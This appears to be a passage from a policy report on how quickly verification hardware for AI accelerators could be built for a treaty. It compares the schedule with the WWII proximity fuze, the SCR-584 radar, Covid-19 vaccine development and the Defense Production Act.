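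The first version worked only in the Navy's 5-inch shell. Its battery deteriorated within months in tropical heat, and reflections from ocean waves could set off the fuze when gunners fired at low-flying torpedo planes. The Navy knew about these faults but shipped the fuze anyway, and had improved versions ready in May 1944.

Other guns needed their own models because shells differed in size, spin and acceleration. The American and British forces eventually had 30 models. The first British naval version was mostly a narrower copy of the American one, but satisfactory output still took about a year from the production contract in fall 1942. Air friction was melting a soldered joint in the fuze's nose, and a wax coating that engineers added to keep out water happened to fix it. In August 1944, the same fault appeared in a new American model that could not use the wax, so engineers had to look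 for another solution.

The same problem could arise in a program that has to cover accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Chinese manufacturers. Adapting a feature from one company's chip to another's may take nearly as much work as developing a new one, even if the principle is the same.

A separate group worked on fuzes for bombs and rockets. In 1942, its leader, Harry Diamond, took two days to design a fuze for a rocket that the Army wanted to use against German bombers. By the time factories were mass-producing the fuze, the German bombers had almost disappeared, according to Kevin Allen of the Warfare History Network.

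### Radar at MIT

The Tizard mission also brought the cavity magnetron, a British tube that produced powerful radio waves only about 10 centimeters long. Shorter waves give a narrower radar beam from the same antenna, because beam width is roughly proportional to the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter. At 10 centimeters, a six-foot dish produces a beam about 4 degrees wide. The Army's existing radar for aiming antiaircraft guns used waves about 1.5 meters long and would have needed an antenna 90 feet across for a beam that narrow.

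The Radiation Laboratory opened in November 1940 to build working radars around the magnetron. On January 4, 1941, a set on an MIT roof detected buildings across the Charles River, and a month later it detected an airplane. By the end of May, an experimental gun-laying radar, which supplies a gun with its target's position, could follow an airplane automatically. The laboratory had a truck-mounted prototype by December. In April 1942, the Army ordered more than 1,000 of the production version, called the SCR-584.

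American forces first used the SCR-584 in combat at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944, 26 months after the truck-mounted prototype. The same step took 16 months for the fuze. The SCR-584 filled a ten-ton trailer, and manufacturers had to turn a system that physicists could operate into one that soldiers could maintain.

The laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff at its peak. The government's wartime research contracts with MIT came to about $117 million, mostly for this laboratory, and the armed forces bought roughly $1.5 billion worth of radar it had designed. Development therefore cost less than a tenth as much as production.

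In the summer of 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, and the defenders used equipment from both programs against them. Howeth reports that they destroyed 24 percent of the V-1s they engaged in the first week and 79 percent in the last month of the 80-day campaign. He gives the fuze most of the credit. But the gunners had also moved to the coast and received SCR-584 radars and new aiming computers, so it is hard to say how much the fuze alone contributed.

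| Milestone | Proximity fuze | Months from start | SCR-584 | Months from start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | August 1940 | – | November 1940 | – |
| First sign that it could work | April 1941 | 8 | January 1941 | 2 |
| Complete prototype | September 1941 | 13 | December 1941 | 13 |
| Decision to produce | January 1942 | 17 | April 1942 | 17 |
| First combat | January 1943 | 28 | February 1944 | 39 |
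| Wide use | Late 1944 | About 52 | Summer 1944 | About 45 |

The start date for the SCR-584 is the laboratory's opening. The months to "wide use" are approximate, since neither device crossed an obvious threshold.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years to deploy a FlexHEG through firmware or added parts looks reasonable beside these schedules, though two years would be faster than either program. Modern engineers have better tools and can buy many of the parts. But these programs are two of the war's most famous successes, and failed programs are easier to forget. German engineers worked on proximity fuzes for more than a decade without getting one into use.

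### Why the work went quickly

Both programs started with a core invention that already worked or was within reach. The Radiation Laboratory had a working magnetron, so it could focus on building radars around it. Section T had a circuit that could detect an airplane and had to make it small and tough. Among verification features, a location check is in a similar position, because developers have already demonstrated it on H100s. But nobody has a method for proving which workload a chip ran that is both secure and efficient.

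Section T could also test its work quickly and cheaply. At the height of the program, it often fired and recovered more than 600 test shells in a day. Porter recalls that it took two days to examine a fired batch, decide on a change, telephone the Crosley factory, and make, ship and fire new fuzes. Section T could have completed 49 of these cycles in the 98 days it would take to get packaged accelerator samples from a hot lot.

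Firmware and enclosures are suited to this kind of testing. A red team can break into an enclosure one day and try a modified one the same week. Engineers can test the logic of an on-die feature on emulators, but they need finished chips to test how the feature withstands a physical attack.

Testing used 1.8 million fuzes, or 8 percent of all those produced, according to Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History of the VT*. Aircraft carried daily samples up to 3,000 miles to the proving ground. If a verification program set aside the same share of its first 10,000 chips, red teams would get about 800 to attack.

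When nobody knew which design would work, Tuve paid for several. Section T investigated light, sound, static electricity and radio before settling on radio in spring 1941. It also had five companies developing rugged tubes at once. In a 1944 letter, Tuve wrote that all five designs were tough enough and had gone into successful fuzes, but the results in production were very different:

- One company never got beyond laboratory production, despite spending large sums on pilot lines for two years.
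- Another made at most 4,000 tubes a day, enough for no more than 1,000 fuzes.
- A company that had fairly successful tubes in 1940 could not exceed 20,000 a day because its design was too slow to make.
- Another made 2 million tubes with such poor characteristics that the program set them aside.
- The main supplier was making 260,000 a day.

Sylvania was probably the main supplier. Howeth says it was the only company able to combine quality with quantity. It joined the tube program in fall 1941, after some of the others, and one of its engineers had required the design to be easy to mass-produce. If the government had chosen the best prototype in early 1941, it could easily have backed a company that would never supply more than a small fraction of the fuzes. Funding several versions of an enclosure or security processor until they reach a production line would reduce the same risk.

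The government also had factories it could redirect. In April 1942, it stopped companies from making radios for civilians, which freed workers and equipment suited to making fuzes and radar. By the summer of 1945, five major plants were assembling 70,000 fuzes a day with parts from more than 2,000 suppliers. Ordinary electronics factories today could probably switch to making enclosures and circuit boards in the same way. Leading-edge chips have no comparable reserve, because the few factories that can make them are already full, mostly with other chips in heavy demand. A government can use priority orders to choose which chips those factories make first, but it can't convert a car-parts factory to make 3-nanometer chips.

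Tuve had unusual freedom to use these resources. *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* (Allard, 1982) quotes a former member of the program as saying its technical leaders could spend money and act without waiting for approval. One organization oversaw research, pilot production, testing and quality control. Its staff at the new Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944. Naval officers helped throughout, and the Navy's ordnance chief risked $85 million on the first production contracts.

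### Keeping duds from the enemy

For almost two years after the fuze's first success, the Allies used it mainly over water. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, had banned it wherever the enemy might recover an unexploded shell. They feared that Germany or Japan would copy the fuze or learn to jam it. Since at least a fifth of new fuzes did not work properly, some shells were bound to land intact.

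The ban delayed the fuze's use against ground troops. Artillery shells are especially deadly to soldiers when they burst in the air, and by September 1943 Section T had successfully tested a fuze small enough for the Army's howitzers. The Army could not fire it at German troops until December 1944. The ban caused only part of that 15-month delay, because factories also needed time to build up a stock.

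The ban was also hard to enforce. Allen reports that when a ship fired a dud onto Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to find it. According to NavWeaps, American destroyers fired the fuzes at Japanese positions on Tarawa that November, which would have broken the rules. The Combined Chiefs allowed use over land in October 1944, initially for antiaircraft guns protecting Antwerp from V-1s. On December 16, at the start of the Battle of the Bulge, the commander of an American artillery group fired the fuzes at attacking German troops without permission. The Allies lifted the remaining restrictions five days later.

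Germany does not seem to have gained anything from the shells it captured. In *Proximity Fuze Jamming*, Salisbury recalls that German forces took 20,000 during the battle but never recognized what they were, because their engineers had told them such a fuze was impossible. This is one engineer's memory, and other accounts suggest the Germans knew more. Allen cites an American intelligence report that German commanders offered a reward for an intact fuze, and *Invention & Technology* says the Germans collected fragments but could not piece them together before the war ended. Either way, they had less than five months between the lifting of the ban and their surrender.

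The fuze was vulnerable to an enemy who understood it. Salisbury had built a jammer earlier in the war at the request of Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's research effort, and the physicist Alfred Loomis, who doubted Tuve's assurances to the military that nobody could interfere with the fuze. In the test, shells that normally went off 30 or 40 feet above the ground went off at about 4,000 feet when Salisbury switched on the jammer. Tuve blamed a bad batch, but with the jammer off, the next shells worked normally. Bush and Loomis had told Salisbury to keep the results from the armed forces, in case the news stopped them from using the fuze. No other account appears to confirm the test, but the Navy's official development history also describes the Army's fuzes as relatively vulnerable to countermeasures.

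The Allies could accept this weakness because they needed the fuze to work only until the war ended. They lifted the ban once the fuze's immediate value exceeded the harm the enemy could do with a captured one in the time left. A treaty might have to last for decades, and the state with an incentive to defeat the chip would own thousands of working examples from the first day. It could also test an attack in private and use it unnoticed, whereas the first shells to explode early would have revealed a jammer.

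A verification feature also couldn't depend on secrecy, which protected the fuze for two years. Rival states would want to examine the feature before relying on it, so it would have to remain secure after both sides had studied its design. Tuve's confidence suggests that someone other than the designers should judge whether it is secure.

The Allies tried something closer to tamper-proofing with the radio sets that identified their aircraft as friendly. Each set had a small explosive charge to destroy it before the enemy could examine it. According to an account published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the charge was so sensitive that rough landings often set it off. Germany still got an intact set when a British pilot landed at one of its airfields in Normandy by mistake, and soon got another from a Spitfire that had made an emergency landing. German engineers also tried to build a transmitter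 that would make the sets reply, to track Allied aircraft, but it achieved almost nothing. An enclosure that erases a chip's keys could likewise destroy good chips during ordinary repairs and leave the keys intact when an attacker opens it carefully.

The fuze's 28 months from start to combat is therefore a precedent for building a new device that works for users who want it to work. Protecting it against an enemy took longer. According to the Navy's official history, engineers were still trying to make the fuzes harder to jam at the end of the war, five years after Section T began.

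## Covid-19 vaccines: what running stages in parallel saved

In 2020, the US government paid several companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines because it did not know which would work, much as it had once paid five companies to develop a vacuum tube that could survive being fired from a gun. It also paid vaccine companies to begin later stages of development before they had finished earlier ones. Moderna's vaccine received US emergency authorization 343 days after the virus genome was published, while a new vaccine usually takes 10 to 15 years. The same methods would probably save a chip program months rather than years, because chip companies already leave much less time between stages.

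### From genome to authorization

Companies test vaccines on people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. In phase 2, researchers give the vaccine to up to several hundred people and look for early signs that it works. In phase 3, thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.

Moderna, a US biotechnology company, developed its vaccine with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical-grade production began, alongside tests in animals, within five days of the virus's genome becoming public on January 10, 2020. Moderna finished the first batch on February 7, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Phase 1 began on March 16, phase 2 on May 29 and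 phase 3 on July 27. Fox Business' *Moderna COVID-19 vaccine has 'favorable safety profile,' FDA documents show* reports that Moderna asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for emergency authorization on November 30. It received authorization on December 18, according to NIH.

The table compares this schedule with the usual pace. The figures for preclinical work and for the total come from *COVID-19 vaccines*, a review of how companies developed the vaccines. The six-month data review comes from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, who interviewed the vaccine companies. The follow-up requirement comes from *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), by two FDA officials, Krause and Gruber.

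| Stage | Moderna's vaccine | Usual pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genome to start of phase 1 | 66 days | 18 to 30 months for tests on cells and animals |
| Start of phase 1 to start of phase 3 | 133 days | 6 months at one company just to review phase 2 data |
| Start of phase 3 to authorization | 144 days | At least 6 months of safety follow-up |
| Total | 343 days | 10 to 15 years |

The two totals have different end points, because in December 2020 Moderna had only an emergency authorization, which requires less evidence than a full license. Even so, BioCentury, a trade publication, notes that nobody had previously developed and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years.

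### Work done before the virus appeared

The period before phase 1 lasted only 66 days in large part because of earlier research. The virus enters cells using its spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike's original shape. Corbett and colleagues had been studying MERS, a related coronavirus, as practice for a future pandemic. They had found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with another, called proline, held the protein in its original shape, and that this worked in several coronaviruses. They made this change to the new virus's spike within a day of the genome's release, without waiting for further experiments.

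The method of delivery was also ready. Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make the spike. Corbett and colleagues had already used an mRNA vaccine to protect mice from MERS. To target a new virus, a manufacturer mainly has to change the instructions, which takes weeks, whereas making a clinical-grade protein vaccine typically takes over a year. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* describes decades of work on mRNA before the first trials, in 2015, of a flu vaccine that used the same kind of fatty particles as Moderna's to carry mRNA into cells.

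Experience with older products saved testing time too. One company told GAO that it did not need a separate toxicology study for its Covid-19 vaccine before proceeding because it had already done more than ten on vaccines of the same type.

A chip program would have a similar head start on location checks but not on proving which workload a chip ran. Paying to overlap stages would not help with workload checks until researchers had a method worth building into a chip.

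### Paying to overlap the stages

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, two months after Moderna's phase 1 trial began. The program, a partnership between the health and defense departments, aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Federal support for Moderna began slightly earlier. Flagship Pioneering, an investor in the company, dates an award of up to $483 million to April 16 in its *Moderna timeline*.

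Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, partly because later phases cost more. Taking one vaccine candidate through early phase 2 trials costs $31 million to $68 million, according to *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development in the UK*. Because the government shared the risk, companies could wait less. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of its usual six months. At least three of the six companies in the program began testing on people before they had completed certain animal studies. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before its phase 1 trial ended.

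All six companies still kept the most important part of the sequence, collecting safety and immune-response data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people. Simunaci reports in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, said his team had "determined the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't."

The government also paid for at-risk manufacture, in which companies make doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works and throw them away if it fails. Moderna announced a manufacturing deal with Lonza, a Swiss company, on May 1, before phase 2 had begun. Making doses early meant that some were ready when the FDA authorized their use, though it did not make trial results arrive any sooner. By January 31, 2021, the two companies with authorized vaccines had released 63.7 million doses.

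This was impressive but well short of the plan. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Representatives of one factory told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that typically arrived within a week before the pandemic. Too few plants could put finished vaccine into vials, too. Shortages like these slowed production even though the government had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts.

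### Six candidates, two vaccines by January

Nobody knew in spring 2020 which type of vaccine would work, so the government backed several. The table combines funding figures from ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) with GAO's account of each candidate's progress.

| Candidate | Type | Funding | Status in January 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | Authorized |
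| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized |
| Johnson & Johnson | Altered cold virus | $1.46 billion | In phase 3 |
| AstraZeneca | Altered cold virus | $1.2 billion | In phase 3 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | In phase 3; scale-up of production incomplete |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Not yet in phase 3 |

These awards add up to almost $10.9 billion. GAO puts total federal commitments by the end of 2020 at about $13 billion, including distribution. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives a figure of more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases.

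Of the three types, only protein vaccines had a record of licensed products, and both protein candidates were behind the rest. A government that funded only the proven type would have had no vaccine in January 2021. The protein candidates, from Novavax and Sanofi/GSK, received $3.8 billion, about a third of the total. That was reasonable insurance, since the newer types could have failed. GAO later counted three authorized vaccines among the program's candidates.

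The six candidates included three types of vaccine, but all of them trained the immune system to recognize the spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, having three types would not have helped.

### What money could not shorten

A phase 3 trial cannot end until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Moderna's trial enrolled 30,420 people, and *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94.1 percent. Only about 1.2 percent of the placebo group had fallen ill, so if the virus had been half as common, collecting as many cases would have taken about twice as long. NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* describes a plan to collect cases faster by favoring trial sites near outbreaks.

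Money could shorten this wait somewhat, since a trial with twice as many volunteers collects cases twice as fast. But money could not shorten the follow-up. In October 2020, the FDA asked for a median of two months' data after the final dose and at least five severe cases in the placebo group, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Krause and Gruber explain that harmful reactions to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and doctors then need time to notice and evaluate them. Protection might also start to fade in the second month.

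Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, so a typical volunteer needed about three months from the first injection to complete two months of follow-up after the second. Even if everyone had enrolled on July 27, that follow-up would have ended in late October. Enrollment actually took until October 23. Moderna's *Briefing Document Addendum* gives a median follow-up of seven weeks on November 11, and the company took a second snapshot of the data two weeks later. Enrolling everyone on the first day would therefore have saved only about a month.

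Some researchers wanted to avoid the wait for infections by deliberately exposing vaccinated volunteers to the virus. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* traces the idea to a March 2020 proposal to save months by replacing phase 3. The American program used ordinary phase 3 trials instead. Chip testers don't face the same ethical problem, so a red team can attack a security processor as soon as it has one, without waiting for a real attacker. For chips, the nearest equivalent to a vaccine trial's follow-up period is the 1,000-hour operating-life test.

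### A worked schedule for a chip

Suppose a government wants to add a security processor to existing accelerators, and two companies offer competing designs. All durations, prices and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

In the ordinary plan, the company finishes verifying the design before it orders masks and wafers, and looks for a packaging line once the wafers are ready. In the overlapped plan, it orders masks and wafers as soon as the layout is complete, while engineers are still verifying the design, and reserves packaging in advance. Both plans include one respin, since nearly every chip needs one.

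| Stage | Ordinary plan (months) | Overlapped plan (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design, up to a complete layout | 9 | 9 |
| Rest of design verification | 4 | 0 (runs alongside manufacture) |
| Masks and wafers | 3 | 3 |
| Wait for a packaging line | 2 | 0 |
| Packaging | 2 | 2 |
| Testing, including attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Respin: manufacture, packaging and testing | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 25 |

Overlapping stages saves six months, or about a fifth of the schedule. The saving is much smaller than for vaccines because most of the remaining stages depend on the one before. Vaccine companies could save months by deciding sooner whether to start the next trial. In the chip industry, competition has already removed much of that kind of delay. For example, Nvidia buys memory ahead of time.

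Ordering early puts perhaps $30 million at risk, with $10 million for the first masks and $20 million for 2,000 wafers. It saves four months, but a second respin would add eight, so on average ordering early saves time only if it raises the chance of a second respin by less than 50 percentage points. The true increase is probably well below that, because engineers can correct most of the faults they find in those four months during the respin that both plans already include.

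The value of a second design depends on whether the first one fails. This table shows the case where the first one fails at the very end, when a red team breaks the corrected version.

| Plan | First design works | First fails, second works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One design at a time, ordinary plan | 31 months | 62 months |
| One design at a time, overlapped plan | 25 months | 50 months |
| Both designs at once, overlapped plan | 25 months | 25 months |

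Say each design costs $100 million: $50 million for engineering, $20 million for two sets of masks, $20 million for wafers and $10 million for packaging. If one design fails, the program loses $90 million, because the other design can use the failed one's packaging reservation. In return, the program avoids a delay of up to 25 months, which works out to $3.6 million per month if it saves all 25. The delay would probably be shorter, because a second attempt could reuse some of the work and testers might find a fatal flaw earlier. If both designs work, the extra money saves no time, but the government has two suppliers.

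If two designs each have a 70 percent chance of success and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 91 percent. But one attack could defeat two processors that use the same open-source root of trust or sit inside the same enclosure. The chance of success would then be closer to 70 percent, and the government would have paid almost twice as much for little extra protection. It should choose designs that differ in the parts most likely to fail, even if one looks less promising at the start.

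## What the Defense Production Act can and cannot speed up

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry toward defense needs, allows the government to give orders priority ratings. Operation Warp Speed used these ratings to try to get vaccine factories their materials ahead of other customers, and a crash program for AI chips could use them too. If every factory involved obeyed, priority would save about two months of manufacturing. But much of the supply chain is in Taiwan and South Korea, where the Act doesn't apply, and priority at a factory doesn't help while engineers are still designing the chip. The government would gain more if it could order Nvidia to design a verification feature, but it is doubtful that the Act allows this.

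### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War with seven sets of powers. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act therefore no longer lets the president seize a chip design or a factory.

Title I covers priorities and allocations. The government can rate an order, and the supplier then has to fill it before unrated ones. Ratings are either DO or DX, and DX orders go first. With some exceptions, a supplier must accept a rated order and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rating on a server order can therefore extend to the accelerator inside the server, and then to the accelerator's memory. The government can also allocate scarce goods, which means deciding who gets them.

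These powers extend beyond weapons. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the Act to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California utilities. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the government used it to prioritize contracts for food, housing and electrical repairs in Puerto Rico.

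The president still has to connect the order to national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that meeting the defense need any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Scarcity would be easy to show for leading-edge wafers, since TSMC cannot meet demand for them. A president who had signed an AI treaty for security reasons could presumably argue that checking compliance is a defense need.

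Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Title VII lets the government set up voluntary agreements among companies, which might help Nvidia, Google and Amazon settle on one design for a security block. These agreements can take months to arrange. When President Trump invoked this power for munitions in June 2026, Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said he had been working to launch an agreement since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

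### A law with an expiry date

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. Congress has since renewed the powers for a few months at a time. In September 2026, it moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11.

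A crash program could guard against another lapse by signing a broad rated contract early and placing later orders under it. But it would also need money. The September extension was part of a stopgap funding law that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, bars the Pentagon from using the stopgap money to start new programs, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates without specific permission. In November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned of a growing risk that stopgap funding would last the whole year. If the restrictions continued, a Pentagon program might need Congress to write an exception before it could begin.

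Congress is also considering a longer renewal with tighter conditions. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend most of the powers to September 2031. It would let the president use Title I only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would probably not stop a crash program, since a president who considered AI an emergency could declare one.

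A time limit could matter more. A June proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the government control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year, plus a possible 180-day extension. The government could use this power to steer accelerators with verification features to the owners who most needed to replace old ones. If AI compute kept growing 2.5 times a year, chips with these features would provide about 60 percent of total compute after one year and 75 percent after the extension. Reaching 90 percent would take another year, during which the government could no longer decide who got the chips.

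### Following a rated order through the supply chain

Suppose Nvidia has finished designing an accelerator with a verification feature, and the government places a rated order with Nvidia for 100,000 of them. If each accelerator uses one compute die and each wafer yields 50 working dies, the order needs 2,000 wafers. That is a little over 1 percent of TSMC's monthly 3-nanometer output, so the order would hardly affect other customers. The table traces the order from company to company, using the factory times estimated earlier.

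| Company | What a rating could change | What it would leave alone | Where US authority ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | Which orders the company fills first | Time to design and check the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American; Chinese designers are out of reach |
| Foundry | Waiting between machines, which could cut 85 days to 32 for a few lots | About a month of processing | At TSMC's Arizona site; its factories in Taiwan are out of reach |
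| Memory maker | Which customer gets scarce memory | Time to make the memory | At US factories; much of the memory comes from South Korea |
| Packager | Waiting for a line, which could cut 70 days to 56 | Assembly and electrical tests | At US plants |
| Server builder | Which customer gets finished machines first | Assembly and testing | At US plants |

If every company gave the order priority, the first accelerators would be ready 67 days sooner, with 53 of those days saved at the foundry and 14 in packaging. Manufacturing and testing would still take 140 days. The 67 days saved are about 6 percent of a three-year schedule from the start of design to rollout.

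How much of this saving the government can demand depends on where the work is done. If TSMC made the wafers in Arizona and packaged them in Taiwan, US law could secure only the 53 days saved at the foundry. If TSMC did both in Taiwan, the Act could not guarantee any of the 67 days. TSMC's planned 3-nanometer production in Arizona would help with the foundry step but not with memory or packaging.

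The Act could still have some effect abroad through Nvidia. A rating would not put Nvidia ahead of TSMC's other customers in Taiwan, but it could make Nvidia fill the government's order before its commercial ones, using wafers and packaging it has already reserved. Nvidia is a large enough customer that this might free all the capacity a 100,000-chip order needs. Nvidia could also pay TSMC for a hot lot, a batch of wafers processed ahead of others, as some customers already do, and the government could cover the cost. For prototypes, a rating might therefore save no more time than paying for a hot lot would.

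The United States also has security-of-supply arrangements that let it request priority in some allies' factories. The Act would not bind those factories, so the request would depend on the ally's own laws and its companies' willingness to help. A government that supported the treaty might agree within days, but one that doubted it might not want its chip industry to use scarce capacity on the project.

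### When a priority rating isn't enough

A priority rating moves one order forward by moving others back, so it does little when the supplies don't exist or when competing orders have the same rating. For example, despite Operation Warp Speed's ratings, one vaccine factory reported waiting up to 12 weeks for supplies. The ratings may have prevented longer waits, but they did not bring waits back to normal.

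This problem would affect a chip program less while it needed only a few lots of wafers. If the program grew to replace most of the world's accelerators, the rated orders would compete mainly with one another. The government would then have to decide which data centers got equipped chips first, and the factories would produce no more chips than before.

Ratings also become less necessary once the feature is part of a standard product. If every new Nvidia accelerator has it, every commercial sale increases coverage without anyone moving an order forward. Priority is most useful before that, for prototypes and for the thousands of chips that red teams and inspectors need. It could also help the makers of a separate security processor get parts and assembly lines.

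### Money for new capacity

Title III is the part of the Act that could increase supply. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon requested another $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. The full request would cover only about 15 percent of the roughly $200 billion needed to replace the accelerators sold by the end of 2025.

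Title III funding suits the early stages of a crash program much better than volume production. Purchases and subsidies for a given industrial shortfall ordinarily require an act of Congress only if they total more than $50 million. The labor in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG roadmap would cost less than that, and so would the prototype program that the Institute for Progress proposed. A program that also paid for volume production of enclosures would soon exceed the limit and need congressional action.

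A purchase commitment may be the most useful form of support. The government could promise to buy a certain number of enclosures or security processors if they passed its tests, so a manufacturer could prepare a production line before it had other buyers. The government could make the same promise to several companies with different designs.

Title III may also help where ratings don't apply. Lawmakers have changed the Act so that businesses in certain foreign countries count as domestic sources and can receive its support (Levin 2025, testimony to Congress). But new leading-edge factories take years to build, so money for more capacity would do little to speed up the first chips with verification features. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, finds that the Act has filled gaps in specific emergencies but has a mixed record of producing lasting improvements in the defense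 industry.

### Can the government order a new feature?

A rating on an order for an existing product requires a company to fill that order ahead of others. A dispute over an AI model in February 2026 raised the question of whether the government can also use the Act to dictate what a company makes, as it would by ordering a chipmaker to design a verification feature. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree. A senior defense official said Hegseth would otherwise invoke the Act to compel it, according to Copp and Duncan in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*.

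Several specialists doubted that the Act worked this way. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said such a use would be unprecedented and could lead to a wave of lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*.

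The comparison with a chip feature is imperfect because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, while a treaty might require Nvidia to add some. Nvidia might also agree to the work, in which case nobody would need to test the law. But Nvidia has assured customers that its chips contain no kill switches. If the government demanded an operating license, Nvidia could argue, as Anthropic did, that the government was forcing it to change its product in a way it thought harmful.

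A lawsuit could use up the time the order was meant to save. If a court suspended the order for six months while it considered the case, a security block could be too late for Nvidia's Feynman design and have to wait for the next architecture, even if the government eventually won.

The Biden administration had used the Act more mildly, in a 2023 executive order that made AI companies share safety test results with the government. Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term. A crash program would need to know what security hardware existing accelerators contain, and a similar demand could help it find out. But an outside team would need much more than a report on a chip to modify it.

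### The proposed Nvidia contract

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, September 2025) suggests using the Act to put Nvidia to work on verification. The report considers what should happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. It recommends a separate project to develop ways to check compliance with a treaty, so that the government could still choose to slow down if AGI proved too dangerous to build quickly.

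A Department of Energy national laboratory would host the project. Sandia is one candidate, since it already researches remote sensing and verification. The government would give Nvidia a defense contract to design hardware-based verification features and could use the Act to make the company prioritize that contract. The project would need less secrecy than AGI development, so it could work with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing FlexHEG prototypes would take around 18 months of concerted research, half the time the Institute for Progress allowed.

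The contract could provide access to Nvidia's designs and signing key, which an outside team lacks. But priority only helps once there is a contract, and that would require the government to define what it wanted and Nvidia to accept the work or lose a legal fight over it. The proposal does not specify how many engineers Nvidia should assign or which products it should delay. Those details would largely determine the schedule, because few engineers know the next accelerator.

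Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act seems to let the government control the distribution of computing resources so tightly that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. But she adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Nvidia created the A800 in response to export controls, without being ordered to design anything. The company decided how to comply, and it stood to lose a large market if it did nothing. A government could create the same incentive by allowing exports of accelerators only if they have a location check, though this would not cover chips sold domestically.

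The Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks, similarly relies on a legal deadline and provides neither funds nor priority in factories. That may be enough for a location check that runs in firmware, since Nvidia has already developed most of the parts and needs little from its suppliers. A deadline for a feature on the die would have to allow for the next tape-out and the year or so of manufacturing and testing after it. If the deadline came sooner, companies could comply only by building a weaker feature or by not selling the chips it covered.

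## Why security against a state takes longer than making a device work

Even if a government ordered Nvidia to build a verification feature and every factory gave it priority, the feature would still have to withstand attacks by a state that owned the chips. Famous crash programs, such as those for the proximity fuze and Moderna's vaccine, did not face that problem because nobody who used the products was trying to make them fail. Testing a feature against a state's attackers could easily add 18 months, and more if the testers find a flaw. Inspectors, guards and other sources of evidence could let a treaty begin sooner.

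### Average performance and the worst case

The fuze and the vaccine only had to work well on average, because one failure did not cause another. A flaw in a chip's design exists in every copy, so an attacker may need to find it only once.

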